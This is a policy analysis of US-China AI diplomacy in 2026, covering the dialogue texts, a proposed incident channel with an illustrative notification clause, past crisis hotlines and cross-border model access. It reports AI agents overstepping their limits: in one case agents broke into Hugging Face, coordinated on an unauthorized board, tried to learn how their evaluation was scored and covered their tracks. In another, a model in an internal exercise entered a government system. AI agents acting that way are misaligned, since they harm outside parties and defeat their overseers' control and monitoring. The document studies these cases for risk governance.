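# US-China AI Agreements: Whether They Are Feasible and What They Could Say About Model Access and Interoperability

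## What Washington and Beijing have agreed on AI so far

The United States and China are the two leading developers of artificial intelligence (AI), and since 2023 their governments have talked on and off about its dangers. In September 2026 they set up an official AI dialogue and agreed to open a direct line for telling each other about serious AI incidents. The published texts on both are a few sentences long. A fuller agreement could also cover how each country's companies and researchers may use, test or copy the other's models, and whether the two countries' systems should work together. What either side could offer on those subjects depends on how AI models reach their users.

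### Open and closed models

A current AI model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, which a computer adjusts during training until the model gives useful answers. Anyone who has the weights can run, copy and modify the model. Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, so the models that qualify change every few months.

The developer of a closed model keeps the weights and runs the model on its own computers or a partner's. A customer's software sends requests and receives answers through an interface called an API. The developer can log a request, charge for it, refuse it or close the account. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights for anyone to download. Users can then run the model on their own machines without the developer's knowledge, remove its safeguards, and keep it even if the developer later regrets releasing it.

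"Model access" can mean different permissions. A company that uses a model through an API receives its outputs but not its weights. A government laboratory testing whether a model could help someone build a weapon may need more access than a customer gets, such as a version with the safeguards switched off, but it can run those tests without taking away a copy of the model. Technical interoperability, the ability of systems from different makers to work together through shared formats and protocols, need not involve access to anyone's weights.

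American companies, chiefly Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, have the strongest models, and they keep them closed. Chinese companies such as DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot make the best open-weight models, which trail the American leaders by some months. This gives the two governments different things to trade. Washington could allow or forbid the use and testing of closed American models, and it could change its mind later because an American company can shut off an API overnight. Beijing could offer advance notice of a release, safety tests before the weights go out, information about unreleased models, or a promise to hold certain future models back. It has little to gain by offering access to weights that Americans can already download for free. A promise about Chinese models is worth most before release, because nobody can recall published weights.

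*How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) recommends a modest exchange of technical best practices on shared risks such as cyberattacks, weapons-related misuse and unreliable systems. It would exclude export controls, open-source policy and access to US models. The official record so far looks much more like this proposal than like a trade in access.

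### From Geneva to Beijing

A Fudan University review traces the official talks to November 2023, when Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in San Francisco. Delegations from the two governments first met on AI in Geneva in May 2024. They acknowledged that AI brings large opportunities and serious risks and needs global governance. According to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, the meeting produced no joint statement, cooperation project or new rules. The American side called the discussions "candid and constructive," and the Chinese side called them "in-depth, professional, and constructive." The process then stalled, which is why MacCarthy and Schonander want both governments to pair senior officials with technical experts next time.

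The only substantive commitment of the Biden years came six months later, in November 2024, when Biden and Xi met in Lima and affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The statement covers only this decision and includes no procedure for either government to show the other that it complies. Both governments included the statement in their own accounts of the meeting, which they did not do for some of what followed in 2026.

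Direct engagement on AI safety otherwise stopped for about two years, a period that *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* calls a freeze. It ended with President Donald Trump's visit to Beijing on 13–15 May 2026. According to CGTN's *China and US agree to launch intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026), Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun, answering a question at a regular press briefing on 19 May, said that the two countries had agreed to launch an intergovernmental dialogue on AI. He added that the two "major AI powers" should work together on the technology's development and governance. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent spoke of coming talks on "AI protocols" and ranked them among the visit's three most important achievements, alongside those on trade and investment. The specialists in *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they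 left unresolved*, a forum by Stanford's DigiChina project, were less enthusiastic, and its introduction describes the "uncertain promise" of the new channels.

### The September talks and the two texts

Over the summer, the agenda expanded to include commercial issues. Before Xi's return visit to Washington, Asia Times expected the risks of frontier models and the protection of intellectual property to top the agenda. Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng, his counterpart in the trade talks, discussed AI on 20 September, a few days before the visit.

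Bessent described the outcome to the broadcaster CNBC. According to now Finance's *貝桑指中美兩個月後在深圳再就AI安全會談*, the two men agreed on a formal dialogue, including an emergency line for AI safety incidents, and senior officials were to meet again in Shenzhen about two months later. Bessent hoped to begin discussing protocols so that both sides would share a view of the main risks. He named runaway AI agents and non-state groups, including those that operate in cyberspace. AI agents are models that take actions through software tools, often over many steps. As an example of runaway agents, Bessent cited agents from the American company OpenAI that had hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. He held OpenAI's management responsible.

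The Chinese side also treated the September talks as more than preparation. China's Commerce Ministry called them the two countries' first dialogue on AI, according to a state television headline of 24 September reproduced in Wallstreetcn's *玉渊谭天：中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*. The ministry presumably meant the first under the arrangement made in May, since the Geneva meeting took place two years earlier. This would explain why both governments promised a "next" exchange a few days later.

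Xi visited Washington from 23 to 25 September. For some hours after his talks with Trump ended, they seemed to have produced no AI outcome. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, wrote that the summit had ended without a formal AI agreement, though US officials had announced plans for an incident line beforehand. Late that Friday night, the US government published a fact sheet, The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). The Chinese government's list followed on Saturday in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), with AI as the seventh of eight items. The two governments' passages on AI, both quoted in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), match almost phrase for phrase.

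| | US text | Chinese text |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the technology | "Super Intelligence (SI)" | "AI" |
| The dialogue | The two countries "established" it | The two sides "agree on the establishment" of it |
| Its purpose | "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to SI" | "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to AI" |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
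| Incident channel | Agreed "to establish a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" | Agree "to establish a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents" |

Trump had begun calling AI "super intelligence" earlier that month. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that, according to the White House, both leaders had agreed to use the term. None of the eight Chinese items records such an agreement, and the Chinese text uses "AI" throughout. The administration applies "SI" to the technology as a whole, and on that reading the two texts have the same scope. An outsider could read "SI incidents" as a much smaller category than "AI incidents", because "superintelligence" in the technical literature usually means a machine far more capable than any human.

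The difference in dates is even smaller. The Chinese wording puts the meeting "in November", while the American wording, "by November", also allows an earlier one. A strict reader might take "by November" to mean by the start of the month, but on any ordinary reading, a meeting held during November would satisfy both.

Neither passage explains how the incident channel would work or defines an incident. According to a separate item on the Chinese list, the two armed forces agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention "as soon as possible". Neither government's AI passage mentions use of the other country's models, copying, testing or technical standards.

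The first official comments differed. Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, wrote that "international dialogue cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" (quoted in Stan, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, 2026). Two years earlier in Geneva, American officials had accepted that AI needed global governance. Beijing called dialogue with the United States an "important pathway" for advancing AI, according to The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026).

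### What each side expected of November

Officials said little about the promised dialogue. On 8 October a reporter asked the Chinese foreign ministry when the first meeting would be held and whether senior officials would attend. The spokesperson, Mao Ning, suggested asking the responsible Chinese department, according to Wallstreetcn's *中美人工智能对话机制首次会议将何时举行？*.

Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster, published a more detailed Chinese agenda. Citing a person on the Chinese side of the negotiations, it reported that time had been short in September and that the two countries planned to move on to specific problems in November. It listed at least three ways forward. The two sides could work out how to classify and grade AI risks, beginning with what makes a risk "major". They could agree on which incidents a government must report, how fast, with what information,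 and what happens if it fails to. And they could place the discussion in a wider framework in which China participates fully and more countries are heard. The third proposal is hard to reconcile with Kratsios's warning. The account does not formally speak for the government, so the list is better evidence of what Beijing wanted to discuss than of any agenda the Americans had accepted.

Bessent set out the American expectations on 10 November in a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York. He said the coming leaders' meeting in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue, which was meant to guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He expected the two sides to compare best practices for testing advanced models ahead of release and for making sure that people stay in charge of the technology. The Straits Times' *US and China should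 stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported these remarks and his warning that there should be "no illusions" about the differences between the two countries.

The mention of testing goes beyond the September texts, which refer only to exchanging views. It is still an exchange of methods, so an American laboratory could explain to Chinese colleagues how it tests a model without giving them access to the model.

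### Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met on 19 November in Shenzhen, alongside the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. It was their third meeting of the year and came three days after Washington announced tighter limits on China's access to advanced AI chips. Accounts differ on what they agreed about AI.

The Chinese account is the most cautious. *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026) reports Xi as saying that the two countries should strengthen communication and coordination to guard against AI's security risks, and should ensure that AI "always remains under human control". It uses Trump's term, "super intelligence", rather than "AI" when reporting that he named it, along with farm products and energy, as an area for more cooperation. It records one joint decision about the relationship in general, to draw up an action plan for "strategic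 stability", and none about AI. It does not report that Trump agreed with Xi's remark on human control.

Trump went further in an interview with NBC the same day. "We think it's good to have at least minimum guardrails," he said, as quoted in BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), adding that he and Xi "didn't get into the definition" of the minimum. In September he had been reluctant to add any guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. His tone has changed, but within limits. Also on 19 November, he said he opposed strong regulation meant to control SI and would not allow it.

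The most specific claim came a day later, when Bessent told CNBC that the two presidents had agreed on the military use of AI. *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report published by AsiaOne, quotes him describing the agreement in different ways in that interview. In one sentence he said that humans should "always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", and that SI should not act autonomously in "major military actions". In another he said both sides agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". The first wording would cover even a single drone's choice of target, while the last might cover only the order that starts a campaign. Either would be much broader than the Lima statement on nuclear weapons. But the Chinese readout contains neither, and the Lima statement remains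 the firmer text until Beijing confirms one of them.

It is unclear whether the exchange promised for November took place as a separate meeting. Bessent had said in September that senior officials would meet in Shenzhen, and in his New York speech he tied the dialogue to the leaders' meeting there, so the two governments may count the Shenzhen talks as the exchange. But neither the Chinese readout nor Reuters' report of the CNBC interview mentions a session of the dialogue or a result from one. On 24 November, five days after the summit, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), a commentary by Gilad Abiri, still described the next dialogue as set for November. It may simply be repeating the September announcement, but it suggests that no separate session had drawn much notice by then.

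### Miami

Trump and Xi are due to meet for a fourth time in mid-December, at the G20 summit of major economies in Miami. Reuters expects them to settle the final terms for tariff cuts on about $30 billion of goods in each direction, and the future of the tariff truce. Bessent said he was approaching the meeting with "a very realistic point of view". He did not promise an AI text for Miami, and the Chinese readout of the Shenzhen meeting contained no such promise. The United States has also asked the G20 not to govern AI, as Stan notes, which makes a commitment by the whole group unlikely. The two governments could still issue a bilateral statement that defines the "minimum guardrails" or publishes agreed wording for the military understanding.

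## How a general principle becomes a commitment: the AI incident channel

The September texts and the Shenzhen remarks state intentions. To turn an intention into a commitment that a government can keep or break, negotiators have to settle seven things: whom it binds, what it covers, what event triggers the duty, what the bound party must then do and by when, which exceptions apply, how the other side can check compliance, and what happens after a breach.

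The Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident, negotiated within months of the 1986 Chernobyl disaster, has most of these parts. It binds the states that joined it and covers accidents at reactors and other listed facilities. The trigger is a release of radioactive material that has crossed or may cross a border and could affect safety in another state. The state responsible for the facility must then notify the countries at risk "forthwith" and supply facts such as the time, place and likely cause. The convention has no inspectors or penalties, and it can work without them partly because other countries can detect fallout themselves. Workers at a Swedish nuclear plant detected Chernobyl's radiation before Moscow had announced anything. A runaway AI agent may leave no comparable trace. A foreign network operator could see an intrusion without being able to tell whether a malfunctioning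 AI system or a hostile government caused it.

### Guardrails and human involvement

Measured against the same list, the three main AI understandings of autumn 2026 have large gaps.

| Part of the clause | "Minimum guardrails" | Human involvement in military decisions | Incident channel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whom it binds | Presumably both governments | Both armed forces, on Bessent's account only | Both governments |
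| What it covers | Undefined | "Any military decisions" in one wording, "major" operations in another | "AI incidents" or "SI incidents", undefined |
| Trigger | None | Any covered decision or operation | None |
| Duty and deadline | None | A human must be "involved", in a sense nobody has defined | To set up the channel, with no date and no stated duty to use it |
| Exceptions, checks and consequences | None stated | None stated | None stated |

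"Guardrails" could mean the refusals a company trains into its chatbot, a safety test before release, or a ban on connecting AI to nuclear command, and each would bind different people. In September, a group of American and Chinese security experts, whose discussions help inform the official ones, made more specific proposals. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Autonomous AI threats leave US and China minutes to prevent nuclear crisis*, they would put nuclear systems off limits to AI, require human control over consequential cyberattacks, and open a hotline for incidents involving autonomous AI. The first is the closest to a usable clause because it identifies the systems AI must stay out of. The second would still need a definition of "consequential".

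The human-involvement statement has a subject and something like a duty, but the duty is vague because "involved" can mean several things. An officer is involved if he approves every target, if he can stop an attack under way, or if he ordered the campaign a week earlier. Exceptions matter here too, because a literal ban on autonomous action could outlaw the guns on some warships that fire at incoming missiles automatically because a human would be too slow.

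The Lima statement on nuclear weapons avoids most of this trouble because it concerns a single decision that very few people can make. The promises have become broader since Lima and harder to break. Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, quotes the Chinese account of the September summit as affirming that "AI must be kept under human control".

Lonergan classes the incident channel and the dialogue as confidence-building measures, voluntary steps by which rivals become more transparent to each other, rather than as arms control. She would therefore not count the missing checks and penalties as a defect of the channel. A notification clause can work without penalties, but to work well it needs a trigger that defines which events must be reported. If a government may report whatever it likes, the other side learns nothing from its silence.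 If it has promised to report certain events within a day, silence means that no such event has occurred, that the government does not know of one, or that it has broken its word, and the other side can ask which.

### What the channel's founders left open

EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) notes that neither government has said publicly which officials would answer the channel, how serious an event must be to warrant an alert, or how the receiver should react.

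The US Treasury has led the talks, but by late September China had not clearly taken responsibility for its side of the channel, according to Wang Zhiyuan (2026), in a commentary on the Chinese site Huxiu. China's Commerce Ministry is one possible host. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that the September dialogue took place under the two countries' economic and trade consultation mechanism, and that the ministry expected follow-up work to continue there. This would place the channel within a well-established mechanism, but it would also tie the channel to tariff disputes, and trade officials are not the obvious people to judge why an AI agent has misbehaved.

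Before the September deal, *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, a paper by Elmgren and Koh for the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), outlined a different arrangement. The State Department, which already hosts the American end of the Nuclear Risk Reduction Center for arms control notices, would lead on the American side. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models for the government, would supply technical knowledge. China's foreign ministry would work with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's main AI regulator, or the regulator could lead instead. Elmgren and Koh want civilian hosts because military channels are especially likely to close when relations worsen.

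A purely civilian line would have missed one of the most alarming cases so far. In spring 2026, according to CNN's sources, the US military nearly intercepted a Chinese vessel in the Middle East because of an AI error, an episode that TechSpot's *An AI hallucination nearly started a war between the US and China* also covers. In Wang's retelling, an intelligence analyst at US Special Operations Command used a chatbot to study a Chinese cargo ship, and it produced a report that the ship was taking nuclear weapons components to Iran. Aircraft had taken off and special forces had assembled when a senior analyst reread the report and found it baseless. The Pentagon would not comment. The military command that held the facts had every reason to keep them secret, and no harm had occurred that would oblige anyone to report the incident. A second IAPS proposal, Godek and Elmgren's *Establishing a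 U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, addresses part of the problem. It would adapt the existing defence channels to military AI in the physical world and add a standing dialogue, with technical, industry and cybersecurity representatives, to agree definitions, exchange information, set notification procedures and review incidents afterwards.

The definition of an incident has changed. In September the Americans proposed alerts for AI incidents that could threaten national security. EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026) reports that by November Bessent was describing serious incidents involving each country's own "SI models". Wang says the political difficulty with the first version is who decides that a threat to national security is serious. He says Beijing wants reciprocity and does not want Washington to set the threshold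 alone.

The second version raises a question about ownership. If a criminal in a third country downloads a Chinese open-weight model, strips out its safeguards and attacks an American hospital, the model is in some sense China's, but Beijing may know nothing about the attack. A 2024 Lawfare proposal for an AI hotline included an even harder case, in which a laboratory in a third country trains an advanced system that begins to accumulate money on stock markets and seek access to critical infrastructure. Washington and Beijing would both want to discuss this model, although neither would own it.

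Elmgren and Koh offer the most careful definition of an incident available: a discrete event in which the malfunction, compromise, misuse or unexpected behaviour of an AI system endangers life or property and calls for an urgent, large-scale response. This excludes gradual problems, such as a model whose performance slowly declines. Clearly hostile acts by a state would go through other mechanisms. The threshold has to be high because minor incidents are so common that officials would soon stop reading alerts if they received one for each. Wang cites a count by the British institute CLTR of 306 cases of AI systems acting out of control in July 2026 alone, or about ten a day.

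The receiver's duties are the least developed part of the incident channel. In the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, Christopher LaRoche draws on the Cold War crisis contacts between Washington and Moscow. As EconoTimes summarises his argument, the US and China have not yet agreed which events warrant a warning or how the recipient should react, so either could mistake a technical failure for an attack. If an AI system interfered with a nuclear command network or launched a military cyber operation, the other government could have only minutes to decide whether it was under attack, according to the experts in AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026).

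### An illustrative clause

The following clause is this report's own illustration. Neither government has proposed it, and the numbers are starting points for an argument.

1. *Parties.* Each government names one civilian office that is open at all hours, with a military liaison officer. Each government also requires frontier developers in its territory to report covered incidents to that office.
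2. *Coverage.* The clause covers malfunction, misuse, theft or loss of control of an AI system that someone develops or runs in a party's territory. A government that learns of such an event elsewhere may report it voluntarily.
3. *Levels and deadlines.* The developer's time runs from the moment its responsible staff have reasonable grounds to believe that a covered incident has occurred. The government's time runs from the moment its office learns of the incident from anyone.

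| Level | What has happened | Developer tells its government | Government tells the other |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Notable | The developer contained the event, or it was a near miss, but it reveals a risk that both countries share | Within 30 days | At the next quarterly meeting |
| 2. Serious | An AI system has entered or disrupted outsiders' computers without permission, or someone has stolen a frontier model's weights, and the effects could reach the other country | Within 24 hours | Within 24 hours, with an update after 72 hours |
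| 3. Emergency | The event endangers lives, critical infrastructure or military command in the other country, or its government could mistake the event for an attack | Within one hour | Within one hour, with updates every six hours until it is over |

4. *Required facts.* A first notice gives the time of the event, whether it is continuing, the general type of system, whether anyone intended the action, which outside systems it has reached, what the sender is doing to stop it and how the receiver can protect itself. "Unknown" is an acceptable answer in a first notice.
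5. *Protected facts.* The sender may withhold weights, source code, training methods, customers' identities, intelligence sources and details of military deployments. It may withhold an unrepaired software flaw unless the receiver's systems are exposed to it.
6. *The receiver's part.* The receiver acknowledges a Level 3 notice within 30 minutes and a Level 2 notice within 12 hours. It reports any effects on its own systems and uses the notice only to protect itself. A notice is not an admission of legal fault.
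7. *Exceptions.* A criminal investigation may delay details but not the first notice. Deliberate state operations are outside the clause.
8. *Checks and breach.* The offices exchange a test message every month. Either side may ask about an event that it believes the other failed to report, and must get an answer within 48 hours. After two unanswered questions, it may suspend its own Level 1 and Level 2 duties.

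The two-stage deadlines follow practice elsewhere. Under the World Health Organization's International Health Regulations, a government must give notice within 24 hours of assessing an event as a possible international health emergency. The European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act requires a bank to report a major computer incident within four hours of classifying it as major, and no more than 24 hours after becoming aware of it. The health regulations also partly address the dispute over thresholds. Every government answers the same four questions, such as whether the event is unusual and whether it could spread across borders, and must give notice if at least two answers are "yes". Neither side controls the test, though a government can still answer dishonestly.

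The exception for state operations is the clause's largest loophole. A government that lost control of a secret cyber weapon could classify the escape as a deliberate operation and not report it. But neither side's military would accept the clause without the exception.

### The Hugging Face break-in as a test

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face. METR, an independent evaluator, found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unauthorized message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. They seemed to have joined mainly to learn how the evaluation was scored.

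Whether this incident was reportable depends on the definition. It probably was not under the American wording of September, since a break-in at a commercial platform is hard to call a threat to China's national security, or even to America's. It fits Bessent's November wording much better, because it involved an American company's own models and was serious enough for him to cite as an example. It is doubtful that it meets Elmgren and Koh's definition, because the agents endangered property but it is hard to show that the break-in demanded an urgent, large-scale response. It would be Level 2 under the illustrative clause, because the agents entered an outsider's computers without permission and the effects could have reached China. Chinese developers publish their open-weight models on Hugging Face, and an intruder able to alter those files could have put malicious code on the machines of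 anyone who downloaded them.

The duty could have begun at any of several moments. Perhaps no human knew when the first agent got in, and nobody could perform a duty that began before anyone knew. Hugging Face's staff could have noticed an intruder without knowing that it was an AI system or whose it was. OpenAI's staff could connect the intrusion with their own evaluation only after someone looked at what the agents had been doing. This was harder because the agents had tried to cover their tracks, according to a headline linked in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026). The US government could learn of the break-in from either company or from the news.

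Under the illustrative clause, OpenAI has 24 hours to notify the government once its responsible staff make the connection, and the government has 24 hours to notify Beijing once OpenAI or anyone else tells it. Beijing would hear within two days of OpenAI's discovery, however long the break-in had gone on before then. Gomez and Machado (2026), in *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?*, argue that a trigger works only if it is clear what data is available to whom at each stage. In this case, one company held the decisive data. The first notice could have reported only that agents from an American evaluation had entered Hugging Face without their developer intending it, and perhaps which files to distrust. An investigation that took weeks established the number of agents and their apparent motive.

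Washington could have met such a deadline in July only if OpenAI had chosen to tell it promptly. CAISI has agreements with the major American laboratories to evaluate models before release, but an agreement to test a model does not oblige its developer to report an accident during an internal exercise. Elmgren and Koh describe incident reporting as underdeveloped in both countries, but they would open the channel anyway because waiting for mature domestic systems could take too long. This is reasonable for a voluntary channel. The order matters more for a binding one, because a government that promises 24 hours' notice of facts it has no right to demand will eventually break that promise unintentionally. Manoj Harjani of Singapore's S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies told Lim and Kok that the plan was missing private-sector involvement, and the Hugging Face case supports his point.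 The clause has a similar gap because it obliges only frontier developers to report. A platform such as Hugging Face might well notice an intrusion first but would have no duty to report it.

China may find this step easier. Its 2025 National Emergency Response Plan lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and epidemics, and its regulator already oversees security assessments before models are released. But the plan does not guarantee that companies will report incidents to the government quickly, and Beijing might still prefer not to share those reports with other countries.

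The break-in would have been far more dangerous if the 700 agents had attacked a model-sharing platform run by a Chinese company. Its engineers would have seen a large, coordinated intrusion from American computers, and a military cyberattack might look the same. This would have been a Level 3 event, and a message within an hour or two explaining that the agents had escaped from a private company's test could have helped a great deal. But nobody could have sent that message until OpenAI noticed the escape, so the channel's value depends largely on how closely developers watch their own agents.

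A quarterly exchange would also help officials notice patterns among lesser incidents. According to EconoTimes, OpenAI disclosed that in June, during an internal training and evaluation exercise, one of its models entered non-public parts of an Australian government health statistics service. OpenAI reported no evidence that the model had accessed patients' records. China had no direct stake in the incident, so the illustrative clause would put it at Level 1. But together with the July break-in, it makes two cases within two months of a model in an internal exercise reaching an outside computer system.

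### Agreed criteria or early practice

LaRoche's criticism implies that the two governments should agree on criteria before they rely on the channel. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution would start sooner. China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026) reports his proposal for "selective sharing", in which the two sides first share limited information about incidents of concern, some of it already public, and leave detailed disclosure requirements for later. Chan calls this a "piecemeal solution" to build on.

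Selective sharing is practical because officials could discuss METR's published findings on Hugging Face without access to secrets or a new law. They would learn what their counterparts consider serious, which is much of what they need to draft a threshold. But selective sharing would do little in an emergency. Public information about the break-in arrived too late to help anyone decide, in the first hours, whether an attack was under way. Chan's method suits Level 1 of the illustrative clause and LaRoche's criticism applies mostly to Level 3, so the governments could begin Level 1 while they negotiate Level 3. The risk is that they might settle for the Level 1 meetings and never finish negotiating Level 3.

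Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy is more confident that the channel can work between rivals. He thinks the two countries don't need strategic trust first, only an acknowledgement that both are vulnerable, and that the channel could become their first mechanism specifically for AI crises. He is right that a government can use a warning from someone it distrusts, because an operator who hears that a file is malicious can examine it. A statement about intent is harder to use, since an honest government and an attacker would both write "This was an accident." Sun also says the channel needs designated contacts, a system for classifying incidents and emergency procedures, so he and LaRoche disagree less than they might seem to.

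### The record of unanswered calls

The strongest evidence against optimism comes from the crisis lines that Washington and Beijing already have. According to a commentary in War on the Rocks, the search for reliable military crisis communication dates back to Bill Clinton's presidency and the two countries have negotiated several agreements, but Beijing rarely uses them when a crisis breaks out.

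In 1999, American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade during NATO's campaign against Yugoslavia. Washington called the bombing an accident. Elmgren and Koh recount that calls on the Beijing-Washington hotline went unanswered. Calls went unanswered again in 2001, after an American surveillance plane and a Chinese fighter collided near Hainan Island. When Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan in 2022, China left the Defense Telephone Link between the US and Chinese militaries unused and cancelled several military dialogues.

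Communication between the United States and China failed at two stages when a Chinese balloon crossed the United States in early 2023. While the balloon was still in the air, China at first did not answer American diplomats' questions and then answered slowly, according to a commentary from RSIS, the Singapore school where Harjani works. After an American fighter shot it down, US Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin tried to reach his Chinese counterpart, Wei Fenghe, on the special line. The Christian Science Monitor's *US-China conundrum* reports that China's defence ministry confirmed that Wei had declined the call. The ministry said he did so because Washington had "not created the proper atmosphere" for an exchange. Days later, according to Fortune (2023), Pentagon official Ely Ratner told a Senate committee that the Chinese military "is not answering that call".

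Belgrade and the balloon resemble the two situations an AI channel is for. In Belgrade, the United States had done the damage and wanted to explain that it was unintended, but could not get through. When the balloon arrived from China, the United States wanted to know what it was and got no useful answer in time. An American company's runaway agents in Chinese networks would repeat the first situation, and a Chinese company's runaway agents in American networks would repeat the second.

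Beijing has given reasons for these refusals. Chinese leaders suspect that Americans use hotlines to avoid the consequences of a provocation, according to Fortune. In 2021 a defence ministry spokesperson, Tan Kefei, said that Washington "should not claim that it wants to set up a hotline" while increasing its military presence in the region, as quoted by the Carnegie Endowment (2021). Some Chinese defence scholars also fear that a reliable way out of a crisis would encourage an adversary to take more risks, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *Understanding the PRC's Selective Use of Military Hotlines*. The same analysis finds that Beijing also sees benefits in hotlines, such as managing crises and signalling its intentions, and cites a call between the American commander for the Indo-Pacific, Samuel Paparo, and a Chinese counterpart, Wu Yanan.

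Godek and Elmgren model their proposal on the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, under which the two militaries have long met to discuss safety at sea. They argue that such dialogues can last when the meetings are regular, the scope is narrow and both sides gain something. The maritime precedent is weaker than this suggests, because China cancelled its meetings, among others, over Pelosi's visit. It still supports their case for regular meetings, since officials who attend them at least know whom to contact when politics allows it.

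An AI channel could avoid some of the old lines' faults by sending written notices to a duty office. The Defense Telephone Link requires 48 hours' notice to set up a call, so a Level 3 emergency could be over before anyone spoke. A call also needs a senior person who is willing to be seen taking it. With a written notice, a technician could act on a warning about a malicious file while politicians were still refusing to speak. Beijing would not have to believe the notice or send any of its own. But if the Chinese office stopped acknowledging the monthly test messages during a quarrel over Taiwan or chips, Washington would know the line was down before it needed to use it.

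## Terms for using the other country's models

As of early December 2026, whether someone in one country can use a model from the other depends on company policies, procurement rules and export controls. No US-China text covers any of these.

| User | Models | Position | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| People and firms in mainland China and Hong Kong | OpenAI's and Anthropic's | The companies do not offer them | The companies and, on the mainland, China's internet regulator |
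| Chinese-owned firms elsewhere | Anthropic's | Off limits if Chinese companies own more than half of the firm | Anthropic |
| Private American users | Chinese models | Open, by download, online service or American cloud | Each user, unless Washington imposes a ban |
| US civilian agencies | DeepSeek's | Off limits without an exception | The Department of Homeland Security |
| Users outside China | Chinese open-weight models already published | Open | Nobody can withdraw them |
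| Users outside China | Future Chinese models | Online use stays open, but some transfers of the technology may need registration or a licence | China's Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) |

### Company rules and a request in Singapore

*Anthropic's Fable fiasco leaves the door open for open-source AI* (Gordon, 2026) says that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic offers its models in China, including Hong Kong. RTÉ reports that some people there still reach ChatGPT and Claude through VPNs, which disguise a user's location. A regional ban therefore works better against companies, which sign contracts and can be sued, than against determined individuals.

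Chinese companies could also get access to Anthropic's models through subsidiaries set up in other countries, until Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) barred any organisation controlled by a company from a region Anthropic does not serve. Ownership of more than 50%, direct or indirect, counts as control, wherever the subsidiary operates. The Decoder, citing the Financial Times, names ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba as companies the rule could affect. Anthropic argued that Chinese law can compel such companies to share data or cooperate with intelligence agencies. It also feared that they would use its models' answers to train competing models.

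The rule is part of Anthropic's terms of service, so the company can relax it whenever it likes, but the US government has no obvious power to make Anthropic sell to customers it does not want. China has its own barrier. Just Security's *Regulate, Don’t Ban, Chinese AI Models* points out that any developer, foreign or domestic, must submit a model to the Cyberspace Administration of China and satisfy its content controls before offering it to the Chinese public.

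In April 2026, a representative of a Chinese think tank pressed Anthropic officials to make an exception and allow access to Mythos, a model so good at finding software flaws that the company had shown it only to selected partners. The officials refused. The exchange took place at a closed-door meeting in Singapore hosted by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American think tank. The meeting was a Track 2 dialogue, in which people outside government discuss matters that their governments may take up later. The White House National Security Council reacted with alarm when it heard, according to Telecom Live's *‘Chinese request’ to Anthropic for the AI model that has scared banks*, a summary of a New York Times report.

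American officials told the Times that Beijing had almost certainly approved the request, but this is their inference. The representative may have spoken only for the think tank, since people go to Track 2 meetings partly to try out ideas without committing anyone to them. These possibilities overlap because many Chinese think tanks have ties to the state, and a ministry could have known of the request without ordering it. *China is quietly anxious about Anthropic's Mythos* (Stan, 2026) reports that Chinese officials privately feared the model could become an offensive cyber weapon, which gave them a motive but doesn't establish who sent the representative. In either case, Anthropic gave the answer itself, and the White House learned of it later.

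### The order of 12 June

Two months later the government made the decision for Anthropic. On 9 June the company had released two closely related models: Fable 5, which the public could use with added safeguards, and Mythos 5, which went only to trusted partners. On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered it to block all foreign nationals from both, including those living in the United States and those working for Anthropic. According to *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic’s newest AI models over security risks* (Chow, 2026), this was the first export control to target specific AI models. Anthropic kept its other models running but switched these two off for everyone, presumably because it had no quick way to sort its customers by nationality.

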